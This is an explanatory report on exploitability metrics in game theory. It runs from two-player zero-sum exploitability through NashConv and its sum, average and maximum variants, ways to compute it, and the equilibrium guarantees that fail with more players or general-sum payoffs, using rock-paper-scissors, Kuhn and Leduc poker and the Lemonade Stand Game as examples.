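# Exploitability metrics for multiplayer and general-sum games

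## What is exploitability in a two-player zero-sum game?

Exploitability is a game-theoretic measure of how much a strategy can lose to the opponent best placed to beat it. Researchers use it mostly to judge game-playing programs. The usual alternative is a tournament, but Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, point out that tournament results can be noisy and can run in circles, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Exploitability depends only on the worst-case opponent. In a game between two players with exactly opposed interests, it also measures how far a strategy is from perfect play. With three or more players, or with interests that partly overlap, the two meanings no longer coincide, and researchers have proposed several other measures, all of which draw on the two-player case.

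### Games, strategies and equilibria

A game consists of players, the actions open to each of them, and a payoff for each player at every outcome. A pure strategy picks actions with certainty, while a mixed strategy assigns probabilities to them. In a game with many moves, such as poker, a strategy gives probabilities for every situation the player can distinguish, so two deals that differ only in the opponent's hidden cards count as one situation. A strategy profile lists one strategy for each player and determines everyone's expected payoff, meaning the average over many plays. Everything below concerns expected payoffs, so a strategy that "cannot lose" can still lose a single play.

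A best response is a strategy that earns a player the most when the other players' strategies are fixed. A player's deviation gain is how much more that player would earn by switching to a best response. A Nash equilibrium is a strategy profile in which every player's deviation gain is zero. John Nash proved around 1950 that every finite game has at least one.

In a zero-sum game the payoffs always add to zero, so in a two-player game whatever one player wins, the other loses. In chess, the payoffs add to one if a win is worth one point and a draw half a point. Subtracting half a point from each player's payoff makes the game zero-sum without changing anyone's best move, and most writers ignore the difference. In a general-sum game the payoffs need not add to zero. For example, two firms can both profit from a deal or both suffer from a price war.

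The "two-player" condition matters as much as the "zero-sum" condition. Schmid (2021) observes in *Search in Imperfect Information Games* that any general-sum game can be made zero-sum by adding a dummy player who never acts and who absorbs the other players' surplus or deficit. This doesn't change the strategic situation of the original players.

### The value of a game

Player 1's expected payoff is u₁(x, y) when player 1 uses strategy x and player 2 uses strategy y. In a zero-sum game, player 2's expected payoff is −u₁(x, y).

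Suppose player 1 announces a strategy x first. Player 2 will answer with the y that minimizes u₁(x, y), so the most player 1 can secure is the maximum over x of the minimum over y of u₁(x, y). If player 2 announces first, player 1 gets the minimum over y of the maximum over x. Player 1 does at least as well in the second case, because knowing the opponent's strategy cannot hurt. If the players could announce only pure strategies, the gap could be large. In rock-paper-scissors with a stake of 1, player 1 would lose 1 by announcing first and win 1 by announcing second.

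John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 states that the gap closes once players may announce probabilities instead of moves:

max over x of [min over y of u₁(x, y)] = min over y of [max over x of u₁(x, y)] = v

The number v is the value of the game to player 1, and −v is its value to player 2. Schmid quotes von Neumann as later writing that "there could be no theory of games on these bases without that theorem".

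Exploitability drops straight out of this. The worst-case payoff of a strategy x is the minimum over y of u₁(x, y). By the theorem no strategy has a worst case better than v, and at least one strategy reaches v. The exploitability of x is the shortfall:

exploitability of x = v − [min over y of u₁(x, y)]

This is the definition that Johanson and colleagues give. It is never negative, and a strategy for which it is zero is unexploitable.

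Finding the minimum is much easier than finding a perfect strategy. Once x is fixed, the opponent faces an ordinary optimisation problem with no other decision-maker. The opponent gains nothing by randomising, because a mixed strategy earns a weighted average of what its pure strategies earn and so can't beat the best of them. In a small game, one can try every pure counter-strategy. In a game with many moves, a program works backwards from the possible endings, which becomes difficult when the game is large. Johanson and colleagues estimated that visiting all of the roughly 9 × 10¹⁷ states in two-player limit Texas hold'em would take ten years at three billion states a second, before they found a way to avoid visiting most of them. No-limit hold'em, with around 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, is too large for this calculation, according to *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues,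 2020). For a game of that size, researchers can train or search for a strong attacker, but the amount it wins is only a lower bound on exploitability, since a better attacker might win more.

### Rock-paper-scissors

Suppose player 1 plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s, and each round has a stake of 1. Against an opponent who always plays rock, player 1 wins with paper and loses with scissors, so the average payoff is p − s. It is s − r against an opponent who always plays paper, and r − p against one who always plays scissors.

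| Player 1's strategy (r, p, s) | Against always-rock | Against always-paper | Against always-scissors | Exploitability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) | 0 | −0.25 | +0.25 | 0.25 |
| (1/2, 1/2, 0) | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0 | −1 | +1 | 1 |

The three payoffs in each row add to zero, whatever r, p and s are. They can't all be positive, so the worst is at most zero, and it equals zero only when r, p and s are equal. The value of the game is therefore zero, and the uniform strategy is the only one that has no expected loss against any opponent.

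The rock-paper-scissors strategy (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) favours rock. An opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds, loses a quarter and ties the rest, for an average payoff of 0.25 per round. No other opponent does better, so the strategy's exploitability is 0.25.

In rock-paper-scissors, every strategy breaks even against the uniform equilibrium strategy. Always playing rock is therefore a best response to the equilibrium, but its exploitability is 1, the worst possible. *Superhuman AI for Multiplayer Poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019), which describes the six-player poker program Pluribus, uses this example to show how a search algorithm can go wrong. If the algorithm looks one move ahead and assumes that the opponent will play the equilibrium, every move appears to be worth zero, and the algorithm may choose rock every time. Doing well against an equilibrium opponent is thus weak evidence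 that a strategy is hard to exploit.

### One agent, two seats

Many games treat the two players differently (white moves first in chess, and the dealer has an advantage in two-player limit hold'em), so a program needs a strategy for each seat. Its designers also usually do not know v. Johanson and colleagues handle both problems by averaging over the seats. The program's shortfall is v minus its worst-case payoff in the first seat, and −v minus its worst-case payoff in the second. Adding the two shortfalls cancels v and leaves the total that the two best responses win. Half of that total is the program's average loss per game against them when the players alternate seats.

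Papers differ on whether exploitability is the sum of the two players' gains from switching to a best response, or half that sum. *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Abe, Ariu and colleagues, 2023) uses the sum. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (Walton and Lisy, 2021) calls the sum NashConv and divides it by the number of players to get exploitability, and *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same average. If both players use (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) in rock-paper-scissors, the exploitability of the pair is 0.5 as a sum and 0.25 as an average.

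A less obvious difference is which quantity authors sum. Timbers and colleagues add up each player's shortfall from the value of the game, whereas Walton and Lisy add up deviation gains. Suppose that in rock-paper-scissors player 1 uses (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) and player 2 plays uniformly. Player 1 is exploitable, with a shortfall of 0.25, but can't gain by switching, because every strategy earns zero against uniform play. Player 2 is unexploitable but could gain 0.25 by switching to paper. Player 1's shortfall therefore appears here as player 2's deviation gain. The two totals always agree in a two-player zero-sum game, so either quantity can be used.

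Heads-up (two-player) limit hold'em is small enough to certify in this way. Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) computed in *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* that even a perfect adversary wins less than a thousandth of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand from their program Cepheus.

### Four properties that hold together only here

Exploitability is so useful in two-player zero-sum games because it has four convenient properties, all of which depend on having a single opponent with exactly opposed interests. The rest of this report is about which of these properties still hold with more players or with payoffs that do not sum to zero.

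In a two-player zero-sum game, the attacker's gain equals the victim's loss, so an opponent who wants only to earn as much as possible will choose the same strategy as one who wants only to do damage. *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (2021) can therefore define exploitability as what a fully rational opponent earns above the value of the game, and get the same number as a definition based on the victim's loss. In experiments, the attacker's reward is simply the victim's reward with the sign reversed. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (2022), which trains attackers against a fixed victim program, restricts itself to two-player zero-sum games because the adversary's goal is obvious there.

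An equilibrium strategy is also safe against every opponent. Let (x\*, y\*) be a Nash equilibrium. Since y\* is a best response to x\*, no other strategy earns player 2 more against x\*. The payoffs sum to zero, so no other strategy leaves player 1 with less, and x\* therefore guarantees player 1 at least u₁(x\*, y\*). By the same argument with the players swapped, y\* holds player 1 to at most that amount, which must therefore be v. The proof needs the zero-sum assumption to get from "earns player 2 more" to "leaves player 1 with less".

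An equilibrium strategy guarantees a player at least the value of the game, which may be negative. Bowling and colleagues put the dealer's advantage in limit hold'em at between 87.7 and 89.7 thousandths of a big blind per hand, so a perfect player who never deals loses about that much to a perfect opponent. Such a player breaks even or better only by alternating seats. Playing safely can also mean passing up a profit. In rock-paper-scissors, choosing each move with equal probability earns nothing on average, even against someone who always plays rock, though Brown and Sandholm note that in more complex games an equilibrium player profits when the opponent chooses suboptimal actions. A player who leaves the equilibrium to exploit a weakness generally becomes exploitable, since the opponent may also change strategy. *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential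 Games* treats this as a trade-off with a limit the player can set. A strategy is "ε-safe" if its exploitability is at most ε, and within that limit the player can use a model of the opponent to win as much as possible.

If a game has several equilibria, the players can take their strategies from different ones and still be in equilibrium. Rock-paper-scissors has only one equilibrium, but adding a fourth move, "stone", that behaves exactly like rock creates more. An equilibrium strategy then puts a total probability of one third on rock and stone, split in any proportion. One player can put that whole third on rock and the other can put it on stone, and neither has a reason to change. This holds in general because of the guarantees just proved. If x\* comes from one equilibrium and y′ from another, x\* secures at least v for player 1 and y′ allows at most v, so the result is exactly v and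 neither player can improve on it. Schmid also shows that the equilibria form a convex set, so there is either one or infinitely many. In practice, two teams can compute equilibria independently and each play its side of the one it found, without worrying about which equilibrium the other team found.

Finally, in a given game, the exploitability of x depends only on x, because the formula takes the minimum over all opponents. *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) writes a separate exploitability for each player's strategy, regardless of what the other player actually does. A win rate, by contrast, depends on the opponent. Timbers and colleagues used A2C, a standard reinforcement-learning method, to train an agent in Leduc poker, a small game that researchers use for testing. The agent lost 0.72 a game to a strong opponent. Best responses to it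 would have won about 2.39 a game (half the reported NashConv of 4.78), slightly more than the 2.37 that best responses would have won from an agent acting at random.

The same thing happened with serious competitors. Bowling and colleagues played earlier limit hold'em programs against Cepheus and also computed each program's exploitability. They measured both in thousandths of a big blind per hand, a scale on which a player who folds every hand loses 750. Polaris 2008 lost 22.2 to Cepheus and had an exploitability of 235. Hyperborean 2009 lost 18.9, no worse than Polaris given the margins of error, but its exploitability was 441. Its designers used a technique that improved its results in play but gave no guarantee about the worst case.

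Exploitability can also make a strong player look as bad as a weak one. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program with one obscure losing line is maximally exploitable, as is a program that resigns on the first move. They suggest also looking at how much training an attacker needs before it starts to win.

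## How is NashConv defined and computed for any number of players?

Exploitability in a two-player zero-sum game is a shortfall from the value of the game. With three players, or with general-sum payoffs, there is usually no such value to fall short of. Deviation gains don't have this problem, because they need only a strategy profile. Player i's gain is

gain of i = max over s of [uᵢ(s, others)] − uᵢ(profile)

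where "others" stands for the strategies that everyone else has in the profile. NashConv is the total:

NashConv(profile) = sum over all players i of ( max over s of [uᵢ(s, others)] − uᵢ(profile) )

No gain can be negative, because a player can always keep its current strategy. The sum is therefore zero exactly when every gain is zero, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium.

Three-player matching pennies, a benchmark in *ApproxED* (Martin and Sandholm, 2023), is a small example. Each player shows heads or tails and either wins 1 or loses 1. Player 1 wins by matching player 2, player 2 wins by matching player 3, and player 3 wins by differing from player 1. The payoffs add up to 1 or −3, depending on the outcome, so the game is general-sum. In its only equilibrium, each player shows heads or tails with equal probability.

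Suppose instead that players 1 and 2 each show heads three quarters of the time and player 3 tosses a fair coin. Player 1 matches player 2 with probability 5/8, for an average payoff of 0.25. By always showing heads, it would match three quarters of the time and earn 0.5, so its gain is 0.25. Player 2 averages zero against player 3's coin toss whatever it shows, so its gain is zero. Player 3 also averages zero, but would earn 0.5 by always showing tails, so its gain is 0.5. NashConv is 0.25 + 0 + 0.5 = 0.75.

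Each of these gains assumes that the other two players keep their strategies fixed, so NashConv does not measure what the players would gain if they all switched at once.

### Where the measure comes from

Researchers usually cite Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, for the name NashConv, but the measure is older, and their paper describes it as "commonly used in poker AI". They used it to test policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a method that builds a pool of strategies for each player by repeatedly training a new one against a mixture of the other players' pools. In Leduc poker, they compared PSRO and a parallel version of it with neural fictitious self-play, an earlier learning method. Neural fictitious self-play eventually reached a lower NashConv, but the PSRO methods won more against a fixed set of weaker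 opponents. As in two-player games, a lower NashConv does not guarantee larger winnings against weak opponents.

The mathematics behind NashConv goes back to a function that Nikaido and Isoda published in 1955. The function takes two strategy profiles, x and y, and adds up what each player would gain by switching, alone, from its strategy in x to its strategy in y. NashConv at x is the maximum of this function over all y. *Exploitability Minimization in Games and Beyond* (Goktas and Greenwald, 2022) points out that choosing y all at once or one player at a time gives the same result, because each player's replacement strategy appears only in that player's own term. Finding an equilibrium then means choosing x to minimize this maximum. This problem has the form of a two-player zero-sum game, with one side choosing the profile and the other choosing the deviations, even when the original game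 has many players. However, it is usually much less well-behaved than the games von Neumann's theorem covers.

With two zero-sum players, NashConv reduces to the exploitability of the previous section. Write u for player 1's payoff, so that player 2's is −u, and let the players use x and y. The two gains are

[max over x′ of u(x′, y)] − u(x, y)  and  u(x, y) − [min over y′ of u(x, y′)]

The current payoff u(x, y) cancels when they are added, which leaves

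NashConv = [max over x′ of u(x′, y)] − [min over y′ of u(x, y′)]

Optimisation researchers call this the duality gap. The first term is at least the value v and the second is at most v, so the gap is the sum of the exploitability of y (the first term minus v) and the exploitability of x (v minus the second term). In a three-player game, NashConv is still a sum of one gain per player, but each gain depends on the whole profile, so none of them is a property of one player's strategy.

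### Sum, average or maximum

"Exploitability" has at least three meanings in papers on games with more than two players. Martin and Sandholm use it for the sum of the gains, as do Goktas and Greenwald. Walton and Lisy divide that sum by the number of players, though they apply this only to two-player games. *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2026) and *Approximating Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games via Stochastic Optimization* (2023) use it for the largest single gain, which is the ε in "ε-Nash equilibrium".

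All three are zero at the same profiles. Away from equilibrium they can be very different:

| Profile | Sum (NashConv) | Average | Maximum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The matching-pennies profile above | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 players, each able to gain 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 players, one able to gain 1, the rest nothing | 1 | 0.001 | 1 |
| 1,000 players, one able to gain 0.001, the rest nothing | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.001 |

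In the second row, each player could gain only slightly by changing strategy, while in the third, one player could gain a lot. The sum and the average are the same in both rows, and only the maximum differs. But the maximum is the same in the second and fourth rows, even though only one player in the fourth could gain anything.

In an n-player game, NashConv is the sum of the players' gains from deviating to a best response, so it is at least the largest single gain and at most n times that gain. A strategy profile with a NashConv of 0.01 is therefore an ε-Nash equilibrium with ε = 0.01, whatever the number of players. The converse bound loosens as players are added, so a 0.01-Nash equilibrium among 1,000 players may have a NashConv of up to 10.

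The dummy player that turns a general-sum game into a zero-sum one always has a gain of zero. Adding it doesn't change the sum or the maximum, but it lowers the average because the sum is divided by a larger number of players. All three measures are in the units of the payoffs, so doubling the payoffs doubles them. NashConv values from different games can't be compared unless their payoffs are on a common scale.

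### Computing the gains

To compute NashConv, a program finds the most each player could earn if everyone else's strategy stayed fixed, subtracts what that player earns in the profile, and adds up the differences. As in the two-player case, finding each maximum is a problem with a single decision-maker, so a three-player game requires solving three such problems instead of two.

If the game is a table of payoffs, trying every pure strategy takes work proportional to the size of the table, which grows exponentially with the number of players. With ten pure strategies per player, the table has 1,000 cells for three players and ten billion for ten.

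Games with hidden information need more care because a pure strategy has to specify an action in every situation the player might face. Three-player Kuhn poker is a tiny poker game in which each player antes a chip, receives a single card and can bet one more chip. According to Ganzfried, a player in the version with d cards can face 4d distinguishable situations. With five cards, that makes 20 situations with two actions in each, so each player has 2²⁰, or about a million, pure strategies.

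The standard way around this is the sequence form, which describes a strategy by the probability of each sequence of the player's own actions instead of each action separately. Say a player holding a particular card checks (declines to bet) with probability 0.6, and then calls a particular bet half the time. The sequences "check, call" and "check, fold" each get the number 0.3. The only constraints are that the numbers can't be negative, that the empty sequence gets 1, and that the continuations of a sequence at each later decision add up to the number for that sequence (here 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6).

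With separate action probabilities, the player's expected payoff would contain products such as 0.6 × 0.5. In the sequence form, each such product is a single variable, so the payoff is a weighted sum. The weights come from the payoffs at the possible endings, each multiplied by the probability that the cards and all the opponents' actions allow that ending. Maximising a weighted sum under constraints of this kind is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. Five-card Kuhn poker has 40 sequences per player, so each best response is a linear program with 40 variables. The method requires perfect recall, meaning that no player forgets what it knew or did earlier.

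This computation requires the agent's strategy as an explicit list of probabilities, which a trained agent may not have. A PSRO agent, for instance, picks one of its trained policies at random before each game and plays it to the end. Lanctot and colleagues convert this mixture into a single strategy with a pass through the game. At each decision, they weight each policy by the probability that the agent picks it and by the probability that the policy's own actions lead to that decision, then average the policies' action probabilities using those weights.

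When an upper bound on a player's gain is enough, *Approximating Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games via Stochastic Optimization* gives one that doesn't require searching for a best response. It uses the payoffs that the player's pure strategies would earn against the other players' strategies. The bound is √2 times the square root of the sum of these payoffs' squared differences from their average. In the matching-pennies profile, player 3's payoffs are −0.5 for heads and +0.5 for tails, so the bound is 1, while the true gain is 0.5. The bound is zero only if all the player's pure strategies earn the same, so it stays above zero at any equilibrium in which a player has an unused strategy that earns less than the ones it uses.

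### Finding a profile where it is zero

Measuring NashConv is easy for any game small enough to write out in full, but finding a profile where it is zero can be hard. In two-player zero-sum games, finding one takes time polynomial in the size of the game. The problem is PPAD-hard with more than two players and, as Wang, Yan and colleagues (2020) note in *Approximating N-Player Nash Equilibrium through Gradient Descent*, even with two players if the game is not zero-sum.

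PPAD is a class of search problems in which a solution always exists. The proof that it exists amounts to following a path from a known starting point to an unknown end. Each step is easy, but the path can be exponentially long, and nobody knows a shortcut that works in general. A problem is PPAD-hard if a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for every problem in the class. The more familiar label NP-hard is mostly useful for yes-or-no questions, and asking whether a game has a Nash equilibrium is uninteresting because Nash proved that the answer is always yes.

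PPAD-hardness is a worst-case result, so particular games may be easy to solve, but exact methods can become impractical when a game grows slightly. In Ganzfried's account of three-player Kuhn poker, an early exact approach could not solve the four-card version. A later implementation solved it in 1.1 seconds but had not solved the five-card version after eight hours. Only one algorithm in Gambit, a standard software package for game theory, could solve the four-card game, and it took 2.5 minutes. Checking a proposed equilibrium of the five-card game, however, takes three small linear programs.

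One way to look for an equilibrium is to start from some profile and repeatedly adjust it to lower NashConv. This works reliably if NashConv is convex, meaning its value at a mixture of two profiles is never above the same mixture of their values. Every local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum, so the search can't get stuck at a profile that is only locally best.

Martin and Sandholm prove that NashConv is convex in constant-sum polymatrix games. In a polymatrix game, each player plays a separate two-player game against each of the others, using the same strategy in all of them, and adds up the payoffs. NashConv is the sum of the players' best-response payoffs minus the sum of their current payoffs, and the second sum is constant in a constant-sum game. For any fixed deviation s, player i's payoff is a sum of terms that each involve a single opponent, so it is linear in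 the opponents' probabilities. Player i's best-response payoff is the maximum of these linear functions, so it is convex. NashConv is therefore a sum of convex functions minus a constant, which is also convex.

Both conditions matter. Three-player matching pennies is a polymatrix game, but its payoffs do not add to a constant. NashConv is 0 when everyone tosses a fair coin. If players 1 and 2 always show heads and player 3 tosses a coin, only player 3 can improve, by 1, so NashConv is 1. The profile from the beginning of this section, where players 1 and 2 show heads three quarters of the time and player 3 tosses a coin, is halfway between these two. A convex function would be at most 0.5 there, but NashConv is 0.75.

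The polymatrix condition fails when a payoff depends on the combination of two opponents' moves. The expected payoff then contains the product of their probabilities, and the second step of the proof no longer works. Adding a dummy player to make the payoffs sum to zero doesn't solve this, because the products are then in the dummy's payoff. Wang and colleagues add such a player so that the current payoffs cancel, which lets them write their measure, NashD, as the sum of best-response payoffs alone, but it still equals NashConv. Their proof that gradient descent converges assumes that each player's payoff is convex in the strategies. Expected payoffs are not convex in general, but Wang and colleagues report that the method also worked well on test games without this property.

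When NashConv is not convex, a descent method may stop at a stationary point where NashConv is still above zero but no small change produces a first-order improvement. Goktas and Greenwald's method reaches a stationary point of a smoothed version of NashConv in polynomial time for a broad class of games with smooth payoffs. This does not contradict PPAD-hardness, because a stationary point need not be an equilibrium.

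### Fictitious play and CFR

Much of the multiplayer work still uses two algorithms designed for two-player zero-sum games. In one of them, fictitious play, every player repeatedly plays a best response to the average of the others' past play. Martin and Sandholm cite an earlier proof that fictitious play ends up in a cycle in three-player matching pennies, even though the game's equilibrium is very simple. Their own methods, which learn the best responses while adjusting the strategy profile, did converge in that game.

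The other algorithm is counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which many of the strongest poker programs rely on. It starts from arbitrary strategies and goes through the whole game repeatedly. At each decision, it calculates how much more the player would have earned by taking a given action than by following its current strategy. It multiplies this difference by the probability that the cards and the other players' actions lead to that decision, then adds the result to a running total for the action, called its regret. The regret is called "counterfactual" because the probability leaves out the player's own actions, as though the player had been trying to reach that decision.

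On the next pass, the player chooses actions in proportion to their positive total regrets. With totals of 3, 1 and −2, it would choose the first action three quarters of the time, the second a quarter of the time and the third never. If no total is positive, it chooses uniformly. The output is the average of the strategies from all passes, not the last strategy.

In a two-player zero-sum game, CFR converges to an equilibrium for a reason similar to the duality-gap calculation above. Each player's average regret is the difference between the average per-pass earnings of its best fixed strategy and what the player actually earned per pass. When the two players' regrets are added, their actual earnings cancel, and the sum equals the NashConv of their average strategies. CFR drives the regrets towards zero, so NashConv goes to zero too.

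With three or more players, low regret does not guarantee that the average strategies have low NashConv, even if the game is zero-sum. The payoff player 1's best fixed strategy would have earned depends on how the strategies of players 2 and 3 varied together across iterations, and averaging each player's strategy separately discards that correlation. Low regret still guarantees an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium, but this is a weaker condition than a Nash equilibrium. Anyone who runs CFR on a multiplayer game therefore has to measure the NashConv of the average strategies.

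### Results in small poker games

Ganzfried's projected exploitability descent lowers the sum of the gains directly. Each iteration first computes every player's best response with a linear program. Holding those best responses fixed makes the sum a smooth function, so the algorithm can take a small step in the direction that lowers it fastest. The result is usually not a valid strategy, so the algorithm replaces it with the nearest valid one. Each player's step depends on the other players' gains as well as its own, so it may move the player towards a strategy that earns that player less.

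Ganzfried's main concern is the largest gain, but his algorithm minimises the sum of the players' gains. He tried minimising each on three-player Kuhn poker with five cards, for 20,000 iterations each. Minimising the sum reduced the largest gain to 0.0016, while minimising the largest gain directly reduced it only to 0.0236, almost 15 times as much. His explanation is that the sum is smoother. The largest gain depends on one player at a time, and that player can change abruptly from one step to the next, so the local slope is a poor guide for the next step.

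The comparison with the two older algorithms, CFR and fictitious play, was less clear-cut. In the five-card game, CFR did extremely well for several hundred iterations and then got considerably worse. Fictitious play improved quickly but oscillated. Projected exploitability descent was slower at first and then improved almost without interruption. It ended about level with fictitious play on the largest gain but well ahead on the sum, so how the two compare depends on the measure. In the six-card game, both older algorithms beat projected exploitability descent throughout on both measures.

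Ganzfried got his best results by combining methods. He ran fictitious play for 1,000 iterations, kept the profile in which the largest gain for any player was smallest, and improved it with projected exploitability descent. Both measures fell well below 0.0001. He could select the best profile only because measuring each one takes little compute. However, the evidence comes from two sizes of one very small game, and the ranking of the algorithms changed between them. The ranking may change again in other games. In one-shot games given as payoff tables, Wang and colleagues found that regret matching, the rule CFR applies at each decision, approximated equilibria poorly.

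Leduc poker, with two betting rounds and a shared card, is considerably larger. Ganzfried notes that the sequence form of the three-player version is too big to store explicitly in memory, so projected exploitability descent can't be applied to it as it stands. CFR can be applied, and Lanctot and colleagues ran it for 500 iterations, obtaining a NashConv of 0.064 with two players and 0.194 with three. Because NashConv is the sum of the players' gains, the average gain per player was 0.032 with two players and 0.065 with three, so it roughly doubled while the sum tripled. The largest individual gain in the three-player run must have been between 0.065 and 0.194.

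## What does a NashConv of zero leave unguaranteed?

In a two-player zero-sum game, a NashConv of zero means that each player's strategy guarantees at least the equilibrium payoff against any opponent, that every other equilibrium gives the same payoffs, and that combining the players' strategies from different equilibria still produces an equilibrium. With more players or general-sum payoffs, a profile can have a NashConv of zero without any of these guarantees.

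### Strategies from different equilibria

In a coordination game, two players each choose a or b. Both earn 1 if their choices match and 0 if they don't. Both choosing a is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing b.

Suppose two developers each train a pair of agents by self-play (training an agent against copies of itself). One pair settles on a and the other on b, so each pair has a NashConv of zero. If the first pair's row player meets the second pair's column player, both earn nothing. Either could earn 1 by switching alone, so NashConv is 2, the highest possible in this game. If both switched at once, they would fail to match again.

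Agreeing on an equilibrium is harder when the players prefer different ones. *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (Ganzfried, Nowak and Pinales, 2018) uses the textbook game Battle of the Sexes, in which a wife and husband each choose opera or football. Going to the opera together gives her 3 and him 2, going to football together gives her 2 and him 3, and going separately gives both 0. If each follows the equilibrium they prefer, she goes to the opera alone and he goes to football alone. Either would gain 2 by joining the other, so NashConv is 4.

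The Lemonade Stand Game has the same problem with three players. In the original rules, from *The Lemonade Stand Game*, three sellers simultaneously choose among twelve places around an island, arranged like the numbers on a clock. They choose again each night for 100 days, and customers go to the nearest stand. Brown and Sandholm describe a simpler version in which each player picks any point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Suppose the ring is 12 units long and each player's payoff is the distance to its nearest rival. Three evenly spaced players then earn 4 each, and none can do better by moving alone. Rotating this arrangement by any amount gives another equilibrium, so there are infinitely many.

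Suppose that each player computes one of these equilibria separately and takes its own place in it:

| Player | Equilibrium it computed (players 1, 2, 3) | Place it takes | Payoff | Best payoff from moving alone | Deviation gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 12, 4, 8 | 12 | 5 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1, 5, 9 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 10, 2, 6 | 6 | 1 | 3.5 | 2.5 |

Each player has followed an exact equilibrium, but NashConv is 5, or 4 if the players can use only the twelve whole-numbered places. Players 2 and 3 are next to each other and earn a quarter of what they expected, while player 1 earns more than it expected. If each player picked one of the twelve places at random, they would be evenly spaced with probability 1/72.

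Repeated play lets the sellers coordinate, since one can stay put while the others arrange themselves around it. But two sellers can also settle into good positions at the third's expense. Zinkevich, Bowling and Wunder, who organised competitions in this game in 2009 and 2010 with nine teams in each, summed up the problem in *The Lemonade Stand Game Competition* as "how should you cooperate, and with whom?"

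### Equilibria with low payoffs

The coordination game has a third equilibrium, in which each player chooses a or b with equal probability. Neither can gain by switching, because either choice matches the other player's half the time. NashConv is zero, but each player earns only 0.5 on average, half of what they would earn by agreeing on a or b.

A profile that is not an equilibrium can give both players more than the coin tosses do. If both players choose a with probability 0.9, they match 82% of the time and earn 0.82 each. Either would earn 0.9 by always choosing a, so each has a deviation gain of 0.08 and NashConv is 0.16. Minimising NashConv would favour the coin tosses, whose NashConv is zero, despite their lower payoffs.

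A player who tosses a coin earns 0.5 whatever the other player does, while one who always chooses action a may earn nothing. The equilibria with the highest payoffs in this game therefore use the strategies with the worst guarantees. In a two-player zero-sum game, players never have to choose between a high equilibrium payoff and a strong guarantee.

In the Lemonade Stand Game, it is also an equilibrium for every player to choose a place uniformly at random, since every place is equally good against two randomly placed rivals. The average distance to the nearer rival is then 2, so each player earns half of what it would earn if all three were evenly spaced. Players who each independently pick one of the evenly spaced equilibria at random also end up in random places and earn 2 on average.

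### Why zero-sum payoffs don't help

These problems remain when the payoffs sum to zero. Suppose we add a dummy player, who never acts, to the coordination game. The payoffs to players 1, 2 and the dummy are 1, 1 and −2 after a match and all 0 after a mismatch, which makes this a three-player zero-sum game. The deviation gains of players 1 and 2 stay the same, so NashConv is still 2 when one chooses a and the other b.

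Equilibrium strategies are safe in two-player zero-sum games because an opponent can hurt a player only by earning more itself. With the dummy present, an opponent can also hurt a player at its own expense. Suppose players 1 and 2 both choose a, and player 2 then switches to b. Players 1 and 2 each lose 1, and the dummy gains 2. The definition of an equilibrium does not rule out such a switch.

An equilibrium of a three-player zero-sum game still gives a weaker guarantee. If one player departs from it, that player can't gain, so the other two can't lose in total. One of them may still lose, as player 1 does here, if the other gains at least as much. The guarantee doesn't hold if two players depart at once, because an equilibrium only rules out gains from departing alone.

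Zero-sum payoffs don't make equilibria easier to find either when there are three or more players. Brown and Sandholm note that any method that worked for three-player zero-sum games would also work for two-player general-sum games, because adding a dummy third player whose payoff offsets the other two makes the game zero-sum.

### Moving winnings between opponents

A dummy player is artificial, but similar problems arise in three-player Kuhn poker, where all three players make decisions. Szafron, Gibson and Sturtevant (2013), in *A Parameterized Family of Equilibrium Profiles for Three-Player Kuhn Poker*, derived a family of equilibria for the four-card version by hand, after examining the solutions that a form of CFR produced with different random seeds. By switching between these equilibria, player 2 can move winnings from player 1 to player 3 without reducing its own winnings.

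Player 2 controls the family's parameter β, which ranges from 0 to 1/4. Players 1 and 3 use the same strategies in both equilibria in the table. Player 1 always checks at first, and player 3 never bets with a 1 or a 3. If nobody has bet, player 3 always bets with a 4 and bluffs half the time with a 2. Payoffs are in chips per hand.

| | β = 0 | β = 1/4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Player 2 bets with a 1 or a 2 after player 1 checks | Never | A quarter of the time |
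| Player 2 bets with a 4 after player 1 checks | Never | Always |
| Player 2 calls with a 3 when player 3 bets and player 1 folds | Half the time | Seven-eighths of the time |
| Player 1's average payoff | −1/48 | −1/32 |
| Player 2's average payoff | −1/48 | −1/48 |
| Player 3's average payoff | 1/24 | 5/96 |

Moving from β = 0 to β = 1/4 raises player 1's losses by half, an extra 1/96 of a chip per hand, which player 3 wins. Player 1 cannot avoid this by changing its own strategy, since both profiles are equilibria. NashConv is zero in both, so it does not measure player 2's power to cause this loss.

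Earlier researchers had built a poker endgame to have this property. Szafron and colleagues showed that it can also arise in a game that wasn't designed to have it. Billingham (2017), in *Simplified three player Kuhn poker*, found the same freedom in an even smaller three-player poker game, provided the pot was large enough.

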